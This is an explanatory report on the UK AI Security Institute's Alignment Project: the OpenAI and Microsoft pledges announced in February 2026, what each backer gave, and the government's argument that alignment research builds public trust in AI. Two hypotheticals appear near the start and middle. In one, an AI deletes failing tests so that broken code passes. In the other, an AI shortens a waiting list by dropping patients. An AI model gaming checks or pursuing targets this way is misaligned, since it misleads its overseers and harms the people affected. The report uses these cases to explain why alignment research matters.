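# The UK's February 2026 announcement that OpenAI and Microsoft would back the Alignment Project

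## What was announced in India on 20 February 2026

On 20 February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft would help pay for the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the fund. The announcement came as the AI Impact Summit, a week-long international meeting in New Delhi, was ending. The new pledges took the fund past £27 million, and on the same day AISI named the first 60 projects to win grants.

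### Alignment, AISI and the fund

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, without harmful or unintended behaviour. The problem arises because developers train modern AI models on very large amounts of text and on feedback about their answers, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Developers then test the models to find out what they have learned. A model trained this way can learn to carry out a task and still ignore limits that the person who set the task took for granted.

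To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a company asks an AI system to repair a program that keeps failing its automatic tests, and lets the system edit every file. The system deletes the failing tests. The program now passes the remaining tests but is as broken as before. The people who set the task hadn't told the system to leave the tests alone because they took that for granted.

An engineer who looked through the files would soon catch this. The fund is more concerned with future systems that people may not fully understand or be able to control. The UK AI Security Institute argues on the fund's website that current methods of training and controlling AI will probably fall short for more powerful systems, and it cites early signs of trouble from small-scale experiments.

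The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests leading AI models before companies release them, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries on emerging risks, and both conducts and funds research on solutions. Until February 2025 it was called the AI Safety Institute. The government then renamed it and put more weight on security risks, according to *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a note from techUK, the trade association for British technology companies.

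The Alignment Project began on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government set out the terms in its launch press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science could apply for grants of up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, contributed up to £5 million in computing credits, which let academics run larger experiments than a university could normally afford. Private investors were to back start-ups with commercial ideas for alignment.

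Grantees could also expect advice from AISI's scientists. The government left this out of its list in the launch release, but CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that was among the first backers, included it when inviting applications. According to the fund's homepage, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, AISI's alignment team can help shape a project and then stay available to discuss ideas. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that AISI would decide the mix of cash, credits and expert help case by case.

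The fund had foreign and private backers from the start. Its founding public backers were UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, both British research funders, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The private ones were Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, Amazon's cloud business, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. A board of seven outside experts advises on the fund's direction. It includes Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. At the launch, the government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute grants, computing or venture funding. OpenAI and Microsoft joined less than seven months later.

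### The summit in New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit was the fourth in a series. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held the first at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and meetings in Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025) followed. The series began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026), written by staff of the American think tank who attended the 2026 summit, describes the emphasis moving from "safety" at the first two meetings to "action" in Paris, and then to spreading AI and its economic benefits around the world.

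India was the first host from the Global South, and the programme reflected that. The India AI Impact Summit's *About the Summit* describes a programme organised under three "Sutras", or guiding principles (People, Planet and Progress), and seven "Chakras", or areas for cooperation. One Chakra was "Safe and Trusted AI", and the others covered skills, social inclusion, science, energy-efficient AI, wider access to computing, and economic growth.

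It was also by far the largest of the four. techUK (2026) counted more than 20 heads of state, 60 ministers and over 500,000 visitors to the public exhibition, though Brookings put public attendance at 300,000. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, opened the summit, and President Emmanuel Macron of France and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke at the opening ceremony. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft attended, as did the heads of Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind. China was almost absent from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. On the day of the British announcement, the White House official Michael Kratsios stated the American delegation's position: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

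Perrigo thought the summit was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some policymakers said much the same. The fund's two new corporate backers had larger business that week than the fund. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, and OpenAI signed up as the first customer of a data centre business owned by the Indian technology group TCS.

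Delegates expected the closing declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday, after the British announcement, which was not part of it. The text that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted has a short passage on safety, in which the governments call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to trust and to economic benefit. They recognise "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, policy frameworks that enable innovation, and the Trusted AI Commons, a "voluntary and non-binding" library of tools and good practice. The passage is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", although the organisers' programme had used "Safe" instead of "Secure". The declaration does not contain the words "safe" or "safety", or mention alignment or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported a cautious tone on dangers from misinformation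 to new pathogens, but the text names none of them.

The Indian government counted 88 countries and international organisations as signatories to the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February and 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The signatories include Britain, the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. Britain and the United States had not signed the Paris declaration a year earlier. The British government said then that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Delhi text seems no better on either point.

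Critics saw the broad support as a bad sign. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told reporters that American endorsement showed the AI industry approved of the declaration, which she dismissed as "another round of generic voluntary promises". Brookings was more hopeful, taking the US signature as a hint that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while it refuses binding rules. Separately, leading AI companies made two voluntary commitments in Delhi: to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to improve testing of those systems in under-represented languages. Neither concerns control of the systems. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and other dangers in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official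 outcome.

The British delegation also went to Delhi mainly to promote AI, rather than to discuss such dangers. Its leaders were David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. According to the UK government's preview, *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), they planned to present AI as a source of growth, jobs and better public services, and to win investment. They brought three development projects: a hub to make AI work in 40 African languages, a computing centre at the University of Cape Town, and an observatory for responsible AI in South and Southeast Asia. Lammy spoke in the preview of "baking in robust and fair safety standards", but the document, published on 16 February, four days before the announcement, does not mention the Alignment Project.

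### The announcement, 19 and 20 February

OpenAI announced its funding first, in a statement that Business Today (2026) dates to 19 February. In the statement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), with the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy helping to administer the grant. OpenAI presented the money as support for ideas that might not fit any one company's plans, and said the grant would not influence how AISI chose projects.

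The web page for the UK government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives 19 February as the publication date, but the text refers to "today (Friday 20 February)". The time difference may explain the mismatch, since India is five and a half hours ahead of Britain and a release published in London late on Thursday evening would have appeared on Friday in Delhi.

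The government credited the announcement to Lammy and Narayan jointly, without specifying a session or speech. In written statements, Lammy stressed building in safety from the start and Narayan stressed public trust. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, added that no organisation would solve the hardest problems alone. There is no statement from Microsoft and no figure for its contribution. The trade press did not supply one either. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* repeats the government's account and adds little.

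OpenAI and Microsoft, named in the headline, were two of six new backers. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the other four as the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The press release lists these four together with most of the founding backers, without showing which were new.

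AISI announced the first grants in the same post. It had received more than 800 applications, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and chosen 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI said its money would fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted, so it enlarged a round that was nearly complete. The government also promised a second round for the summer. By August 2026, according to the fund's homepage, applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

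The announcement raises three disputed questions. The first is whether money from companies that build advanced AI compromises research into its dangers, even if, as OpenAI maintains, the funder plays no part in choosing the projects. The second is whether about £27 million is enough, given how fast the companies are advancing and how many applicants the fund turned away. The third is whether paying for research can replace binding rules for companies. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reported Amnesty International's complaint about the summit as a whole, that voluntary pledges are no substitute for enforceable regulation. The UK government has to answer that complaint too, because it announced a research fund at the summit.

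## What Microsoft, OpenAI and the other backers pledged

The fund has 16 backers, but only three contributions have a published amount: OpenAI's $7.5 million, up to C$1 million (about £550,000) from Canada, and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft's later announcements with AISI include no figure for its contribution. Most of the £27 million therefore can't be attributed to specific backers from published figures, though the totals put some limits on who gave what.

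### OpenAI's grant

OpenAI called its pledge a grant and described computing access as an optional extra that projects might get on top of their funding. This suggests the $7.5 million is cash rather than credits for using OpenAI's models, though the company did not say so explicitly.

The grant is worth about £5.6 million, which is about 21% of the £27 million and nearly half of the £12 million that the UK AI Security Institute counted as new in February. It is the largest amount on record for any single backer.

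Renaissance Philanthropy's role is less clear, since it helps administer this grant and also counts as a backer in its own right. It may have added its own money, or the government may have included it only because it handles OpenAI's.

### Microsoft's "support"

At the top of its press release, the UK government wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft "pledge new funding". Where it added up the money, it listed £5.6 million from OpenAI and only "additional support from Microsoft and others". "Funding" suggests money, while "support" could also include goods or services. Microsoft could easily have given credits for Azure, its cloud computing business, as Amazon gave computing credits at the project's launch. But this is a guess, and cash fits the government's wording at least as well.

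Some press coverage made the pledge sound more definite than it was. UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute* reported that the two firms had together promised "millions in new funding". GovCon Exec's *OpenAI, Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project to Strengthen Safe AI Development* also credited both with additional funding. Neither article gave a figure for Microsoft. OpenAI's grant alone is worth millions, so the UKTN report doesn't show that Microsoft also gave millions.

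Later statements did not supply the missing figures. On 5 March 2026 Narayan told Parliament in a written answer that the Alignment Project was "a funding consortium distributing up to £27m", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not break the sum down by backer. In the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, writes that Microsoft has "invested in collaborations" with AI safety and security institutes. Crampton gives no amount there, and the phrase could refer to staff time and joint research as easily as to money.

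Official accounts might not settle the matter either. A grantee's institution signs its contract with "the funder(s)", according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the AI Security Institute's document for applicants. A backer may therefore be able to pay a grantee without the money passing through DSIT. Computing credits would not reach the department as cash.

### Microsoft's separate agreement with AISI

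Microsoft and AISI announced a separate agreement on 5 May 2026, less than three months after Microsoft joined the fund. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents it alongside a similar agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body. Microsoft said the two agreements together cover tests of its frontier models (its most capable ones), checks on their safeguards, and work to reduce large risks to national security and public safety.

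Under the British agreement, Microsoft and AISI will work on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. They will also study how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive contexts. In its transparency report, Microsoft gives personal advice, health questions and emotional support as examples.

*Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the announcement from the AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the same research as Microsoft's announcement but omits Microsoft's statement that the work includes testing its models. The trade press treated the testing as the main news, as in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Neither Microsoft nor AISI explained when AISI would see a model, how much access its staff would have, or whether they could publish what they found, so it is hard to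 tell how much the agreement obliges Microsoft to do.

Neither announcement mentions money or the Alignment Project, so the May agreement does not supply the missing details of the February pledge. Unlike the fund, the agreement is mostly about measuring what models can do and whether their safeguards hold. It may still be more useful to AISI than a modest sum of money, because only Microsoft can give access to its unreleased models.

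### How much Microsoft could have given

The fund grew from over £15 million in July 2025 to £27 million in February 2026, so about £12 million was new. Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million leaves about £6.4 million. That has to cover Microsoft, the four other backers that joined in February, and any increases by the founding backers, including the British government itself. Microsoft's share could then be at most about £6.4 million, but only on these assumptions:

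- The £27 million includes Microsoft's contribution. If Microsoft gave credits and the government left them out of the total, the totals put no limit on their value.
- No founding backer reduced its pledge after July 2025. If one had withdrawn £2 million, for example, the new money would have been £14 million, and Microsoft could have given up to £8.4 million.
- The government counted the same kinds of contribution both times. If Amazon's £5 million in credits was in the first total but not the second, the limit rises to £11.4 million. If the credits were only in the second total, the limit falls to £1.4 million.
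- The rounding is small. The government gave both totals as "over" a round number. If the first was between £15 million and £16 million and the second between £27 million and £28 million, the limit could be anywhere from £5.4 million to £7.4 million.

The first total may have been near the top of its range. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* put it at C$29 million, or about £16 million at the exchange rate the outlet seems to have used when it converted the £1 million maximum grant to C$1.8 million. However, AISI itself put the new money at £12 million, so £6.4 million remains the best single estimate of the limit.

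Microsoft probably gave well under this. If it had matched OpenAI, everyone else who added money would have given only about £800,000 between them. An equal split among Microsoft and the other four new backers would be about £1.3 million each, although there is no reason to think they gave equal amounts. The government would also have had an obvious reason to publish a large figure from a company it named in its headline. This makes a large cash gift less likely but does not rule one out.

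### What the £27 million includes

Amazon's credits probably came on top of the original £15 million. AISI told applicants in August 2025 that it had £15 million "available for distribution to awarded research proposals", and separately described a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers". Davidson's (2025) announcement for CIFAR, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, also listed the credits "in addition" to the money.

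Other accounts are more ambiguous. In its launch press release, the UK government presented grants, credits and venture capital as three forms of support from a fund "backed by over £15 million", and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* described the project similarly. AISI's answer to applicants deserves more weight because they wanted to know how many projects the money would cover. But AISI may have counted differently in February 2026, when it wrote that the £27 million would support "people, time, compute and collaboration".

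Amazon may not be the only company providing computing power. At the launch, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would provide some too. By August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was advertising API credits as well as cloud computing. These credits are prepaid use of a company's AI models through its programming interface, and AISI did not name the companies supplying them. Credits are hard to compare with cash because a company can count them at its normal selling price even when the service costs it much less to provide.

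AISI told applicants that for-profit companies might receive venture capital instead of grants, with the investor taking a stake in the company. The Safe AI Fund, which BetaKit describes as a Silicon Valley venture firm, and Sympatico Ventures presumably contribute this way. The government has not said whether their investments count towards the £27 million.

AISI cannot spend the whole fund as it chooses. Canada reserved its contribution for Canadian research, and AISI told applicants that only some funders would accept applications from for-profit companies. According to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), the Canadian money supports four projects with C$165,000 each for one year, and possibly for a second. The first year costs C$660,000 and two full years would cost C$1.32 million, so neither total matches the C$1 million in the headline.

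The table below sets out what is known about each backer.

| Backer | Joined | Form of contribution | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Grant, apparently cash | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Unknown | None |
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million, probably outside the original £15 million |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing resources, according to Transformer | None |
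| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | July 2025 | Grants to Canadian projects | Up to C$1 million (about £550,000) |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | Unknown | None |
| AISI, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency | July 2025 | UK public funding; split unknown | None |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | Philanthropy or investment; split unknown | None |
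| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Philanthropy or investment; split unknown | None |

### The share of UK public money

It is not clear how much of the fund comes from British taxpayers. National Technology News' *DSIT launches international coalition for safe AI development* attributed all of the original £15 million to the government. This appears to be a mistake, because the UK AI Security Institute's official grant listing described a £15 million fund with support from government, industry and philanthropy, and CIFAR presented Canada's money as part of it.

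Subtracting the OpenAI and Canadian contributions from £27 million leaves about £20.9 million for the 13 remaining backers. The three British public bodies could have supplied most of this or only a small part. Some of their money may come from budgets they already had for similar research. At the launch, Charlotte Deane of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of UK Research and Innovation, spoke of "coordinating our efforts" with AISI. Nora Ammann of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency said the fund would complement the agency's existing programme on safe AI, but neither she nor Deane gave an amount.

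The split affects how much the fund depends on companies. If £20 million were public money, AISI could lose every corporate backer and still run a large programme. If the public share were only a few million pounds, OpenAI's withdrawal alone would leave a serious shortfall.

### From "available" to "awarded"

In February the government described over £27 million as "now available", but two weeks later Narayan gave the figure as "up to £27m" in a written answer. In June the fund's website still described "a global fund of over £27 million", according to the UK AI Security Institute. By August the institute reported that over £27 million "were awarded" to more than 60 projects in the first round.

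If the August wording is right, the first round used up the whole £27 million. This was not obvious in February, because the government also promised a second round in the same press release, and some of the money could have been for that.

The £27 million averages £450,000 across 60 projects, a little below the middle of the fund's usual range of £50,000 to £1 million. Grants vary widely, with each Canadian project receiving only about £90,000 for its first year. If £5 million of the total is computing credits, the average falls to about £367,000 in money.

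Awards are paid out over time. AISI told applicants that it would normally pay monthly in arrears, once grantees had reported on their milestones, and would make a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. If a grantee cannot finish a project, the funders can stop paying or ask for part of the money back. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly and six months to two years for projects in the wider programme. A two-year project that began in early 2026 would still be receiving money in early 2028, so researchers had probably received much less than £27 million by August.

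## The government's case: public trust, adoption and AI "under control"

The British government has defended the Alignment Project both as protection against dangerous AI and as a way to get more people using AI. In February 2026 ministers mostly emphasised the second reason.

### The argument from trust to adoption

The argument has four steps:

1. Britain gets the benefits of AI only if people and organisations use it. In its press release the UK government mentioned higher productivity, faster medical scans and new jobs.
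2. Distrust stops many of them from using it. Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption".
3. Alignment research makes AI systems do what people intend, which removes a reason for distrust.
4. Paying for alignment research therefore raises trust, and more people use AI.

Lammy similarly credited Britain's "strong safety foundations" with putting the country in a position to start benefiting from AI.

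The government has also made wider use of AI a target in itself. In March 2026 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised the fastest AI adoption in the G7, according to the government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic 'big choices'*.

Ministers could defend the fourth step by arguing that alignment research helps prevent failures that would put people off AI. The step looks weaker if it means that people will hear about the research and feel reassured, since very few will ever read an alignment paper. But people would notice if AI systems at their bank or hospital started doing things nobody had asked for, and they might then avoid AI products that work well. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), a think tank paper, gives two precedents. Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Genetically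 modified crops still have a small market in many countries because the public dislikes them, although they could help with food shortages. On this view, alignment research is a kind of insurance, and £27 million is a small premium if it makes one such failure less likely. Ministers didn't spell this out in February, but it is probably the best version of their case.

### What "safe, secure and under control" means

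The government described the fund's aim as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and under control". The release defines alignment but not these three terms, so the discussion below uses their usual meanings.

An AI system is safe if it doesn't harm people. Safety is the broadest of the three promises, because it concerns results and covers any kind of harm. People also define it in different ways. When interviewers for DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* asked British firms to define safe use of AI, most talked about having a person check the output, many about protecting data, and some about physical safety or following regulations.

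A system is secure if outsiders can't steal it, tamper with it or hijack it. The government also uses "secure" to refer to national security, which Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, put at the centre of AISI's work when the fund began.

A system is under control if people can correct, restrain or stop it. A promise to keep AI under control therefore means that people will retain this power however well the system behaves.

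A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, hospital managers might tell an AI system that schedules operations to shorten the waiting list, and it might do so by removing patients who are slow to answer letters. The system would be secure, because no outsider had broken in, and under control, because staff could switch it off, but it would still have harmed patients. A dishonest manager could get the same result by ordering a perfectly obedient system to remove those patients. Or the system might schedule operations faultlessly for years while the hospital lost the ability to run without it. It would then be safe so far, but no longer under anyone's control.

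Alignment research is meant to prevent a system from pursuing the managers' target in a way they never wanted. It should also help people stay in control, and when the UK government launched the fund, it listed research on keeping AI "transparent and responsive to human oversight". Alignment research offers much less protection against the dishonest manager, because the system would be doing exactly what its user intended. It also wouldn't do much about a criminal who steals a password and takes over the system, although a well-aligned model might refuse some suspicious orders. The fund can therefore help make AI safe and keep it under control, but security depends mostly on other work.

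### How the wording changed between July 2025 and February 2026

When the government launched the fund in July 2025, it used nearly the same three terms, "safety, security, and human control", and said the purpose was to protect citizens. In the February 2026 announcement, it used the terms to describe AI systems and did not mention citizens.

| Theme | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting citizens | "to protect citizens"; two mentions of national security | No mention of citizens or national security; a warning about "global safety and governance" |
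| Human control | "human control"; AI that stays responsive to oversight | "under control"; a warning about models that are hard to control |
| Growth | "growth" and "high-skilled jobs" | "national renewal", productivity and new jobs |
| Public services | "better public services" | AI that "rewires public services"; faster medical scans |
| Trust | A barrier to adoption, mentioned late in the text | A barrier to adoption, stressed from the opening sentence |

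The government had already made the argument about trust in July, when it called trust one of the largest barriers to adoption. It emphasised the point more in February, using the word "trust" five times, compared with three in July, even though the February release was shorter.

The government's warnings were milder in February than in July. In July it said that current methods of controlling AI would probably not be enough for more capable systems, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, warned of systems acting "beyond our ability to control". The February release has no statement from an AISI scientist and warns only that powerful models could "pose challenges". The summit's focus on spreading AI's benefits may partly explain the change. Human control remained a theme, and the Prime Minister made a statement on it in November 2026.

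The government's claim also changed in two smaller ways. In July it wrote that *solving* alignment would remove the barrier of trust, while in February Narayan said that alignment *research* "tackles this head-on". Research can go on for years without solving the problem, so Narayan was promising a benefit much sooner. The definition of alignment also changed, from AI that acts "in our interests" to AI that acts "as we intend". People sometimes intend things that are bad for themselves or others, so the newer definition is weaker. It is also closer to what most alignment researchers study.

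### Distrust among the public

The best support for Narayan's claim is the Tony Blair Institute's survey, for which the polling company Ipsos questioned 3,727 UK adults in May and June 2025. Of these, 38% chose a lack of trust in the content as a barrier to using generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). This was the most common answer, ahead of privacy at 32% and ethical concerns at 28%.

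Trust plays a smaller role in a much larger government survey. DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 UK adults between November 2025 and March 2026, and asked those who had not recently used generative AI why. The most common reason, at 44%, was that they preferred to do things without it. 33% worried about privacy or security, 32% felt they didn't know enough, and 31% worried that it might be inaccurate. Some of the 44% may prefer to avoid AI because they distrust it, but the figures don't show how many. DSIT's question is the better test of what stops people from using AI, because DSIT asked only non-users, and asked for their own reasons, while the think tank also put its question to users.

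Many people use AI without trusting it much. In the same DSIT survey, 74% of adults named inaccurate information as a risk of AI, and 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months, so at least 33% had used it and also named that risk. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* reported a similar gap in a 2026 survey by the consultancy EY, in which 74% of Britons had used AI recently but only 43% trusted companies that use AI in their services.

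People who use AI more also tend to think better of it. In the Tony Blair Institute's survey, 56% of workers who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it weekly at work. The link remained after the think tank adjusted for age, income, education and other factors. But the think tank acknowledged that using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or that those who already like it may use it more. If people come to trust AI mostly by using it, persuading them to try it would do more for adoption than funding alignment research.

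The government's case is stronger for public services, where people often can't choose whether AI affects them. A patient can't easily refuse the software that reads a scan, but patients, staff and voters can oppose its introduction. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reported a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta. It found that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there. Opposition on that scale gives ministers good reason to worry about trust, even if most people are happy to use a chatbot at home.

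### Distrust among firms

Firms cite different barriers to adopting AI. DSIT's researchers surveyed 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025, when 16% were using AI. Asked what had prevented them from adopting it, 71% said they had not identified a use for it and 60% said they lacked skills or knowledge. Fewer cited cost (23%) or ethical concerns (22%).

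The survey did not list trust as an answer, so it can't show exactly where trust would rank. The closest listed answer was ethical concerns. Of the firms that had such concerns, 80% rated them a significant barrier, the highest share for any item, but few firms had them. Multiplying that 80% by the share of firms with ethical concerns shows that about 18% of all firms considered them a significant barrier. The same calculation for having found no use for AI gives about 44%.

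DSIT's researchers asked about trust directly in 100 follow-up interviews. Most businesses said their doubts had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. The exceptions included a transport business that tried AI cameras on its trucks, found them unreliable and did not install any more. Better cameras would probably have overcome its distrust.

Adoption has since risen quickly. The ONS, the national statistics office, reported in July 2026 that about 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. Some 41% reported no barriers to adopting it. Among firms that reported barriers, a lack of expertise was one of the most common, and cost affected 7% to 14%, depending on the size of the firm. The ONS says 38,637 businesses responded, a response rate of 26.7%. However, 38,637 may be the number it approached, which would mean about 10,300 replies, still a large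 sample.

Trust may matter more to very small firms. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* names trust, cost and skills as barriers for them. The article covers Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, a May 2026 survey of 1,320 firms with fewer than 250 employees, in which 21% used AI regularly.

Narayan's description of trust as one of the biggest barriers therefore fits the public fairly well, but it seems wrong for most firms. Firms account for much of the productivity the government hopes to gain.

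### What alignment research can and can't fix

Even where distrust does keep people from using AI, alignment research helps only if it addresses their concerns. In DSIT's survey of the public, the most common worries after inaccuracy were privacy and security (69%), false or misleading information (64%), job losses (63%) and deliberately misleading images or videos (62%).

Alignment research could make AI more accurate in some cases. A model may answer confidently despite having information that casts doubt on the answer, and training it to express that uncertainty honestly is an alignment problem. The Tony Blair Institute argues that research on truthfulness would improve public attitudes for this reason. Other mistakes happen because the model lacks the information or ability to answer correctly, and fixing those takes a more capable model.

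Alignment research can do less about the other worries. Privacy depends largely on what companies do with people's data, and a system that makes a fake video on request is doing what its user intended. Success could even make people more worried about jobs, because employers can more easily replace staff with a system that reliably does what they want. *UK Compass*, by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that 74% of UK adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 68% thought it would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Its December 2025 survey had an effective sample of 2,774.

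AISI set up the fund mainly for more powerful future systems, while most of these worries are about products people already use. The research could therefore meet its goals and still have little effect on public opinion for years.

### Whether safety research changes trust

No study seems to have tested whether alignment research, or news of it, makes people trust AI more. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told people about other technical or ethical safeguards.

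In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. Some read only that an AI adviser would invest it. Others read that a reliable agency had certified the AI adviser, and others that a mathematical proof showed it would always take their preferences into account. A comparison group had a certified human adviser. Such a proof covers every possible input, so it is stronger evidence than any test, and the researchers expected it to raise trust the most.

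The level of assurance had almost no effect on the outcomes overall, although the median investment was somewhat higher with the proven adviser, at €65,000 compared with €50,000. People's trust did change when they learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed. The experiment used an imaginary situation and an unfamiliar financial product, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to a safer chatbot. But it is some evidence against the idea that technical assurances alone reassure the public. It fits better with the insurance version of the government's argument, in which research affects trust by preventing bad results.

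General statements about ethics seem to do little to build trust either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, summarises an online experiment that Kleizen and colleagues ran in Belgium. Information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust in government AI projects, and their existing views on privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better.

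In Opinium's *Public attitudes to the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 41% of those who distrusted AI in public services said proven accuracy and reliability would raise their trust, and 30% said strong regulation and accountability would. This is the most direct survey support for the government's view that better-behaved AI would win people over. However, respondents wanted proof that AI can do particular jobs, such as planning lessons, and alignment research would supply only some of that proof.

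Other surveys show strong demand for rules. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 72% of respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 65% said the same of procedures for appealing against AI decisions. The sample was 3,513 British adults, surveyed in late 2024, according to the Tony Blair Institute. In DSIT's survey, 80% agreed that legislation was needed to make AI safer. Neither survey seems to have offered research as an alternative, so these figures can't show that rules would do more for trust than research. The investment experiment also suggests that people are poor judges of what would change their own minds.

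Public trust in AI may depend as much on who stands behind it as on what they do. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) surveyed 3,235 people in Britain and Japan. In both countries, people who trusted the government, university scientists and other people in general were more likely to trust AI. The study can't prove that one kind of trust causes the other, but it would make sense for people to judge a technology they don't understand by the institutions responsible for it.

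Many alignment researchers work at universities, and 75% of adults in DSIT's survey trusted university scientists at least a fair amount to give accurate information about science and technology. 38% said the same of ministers and MPs, the only group below half. In the *UK Compass* survey, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. If ministers want the fund's research to build trust, they may do better to let the scientists announce the results.

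### Trust and trustworthiness

Some people object to making trust a goal at all, because they think trust is only good when the thing trusted deserves it. Tausch and colleagues write that people may refuse to use a reliable system or rely too heavily on an unreliable one. A campaign that raised trust in every AI product would fix the first problem and make the second worse. The government's own July 2025 warning about methods of control gives people reason to be cautious about future systems.

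Some firms may already trust AI too much. A few told DSIT's interviewers that they did not check what ChatGPT produced. Others had more faith in systems from big brands, which they assumed were better tested or more secure. By naming OpenAI and Microsoft as partners in a safety project, the government could strengthen that assumption before the research has made either company's products safer.

The government can reply that alignment research is one of the few ways to raise trust honestly. Advertising can make people trust a bad product, but successful alignment research improves the product, and trust can follow from that. The government drew this distinction in the 2024 edition of *Public attitudes to data and AI*, which set the goal of "justified trust", a phrase the Tony Blair Institute also uses. The February 2026 release does not include the word "justified", but paying for alignment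 research is consistent with that goal.

This reply works as long as the research gives people more reason to trust AI. But alignment researchers may find that leading models are less reliable than people think, in which case the public should trust those models less until their developers fix them. The fund's success might then slow adoption, which would be awkward for ministers who had promised that the research would speed it up. The reason they gave in July 2025, protecting citizens, holds whether or not the research increases trust in AI.

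## The companies' case for paying, and whether their money compromises the research

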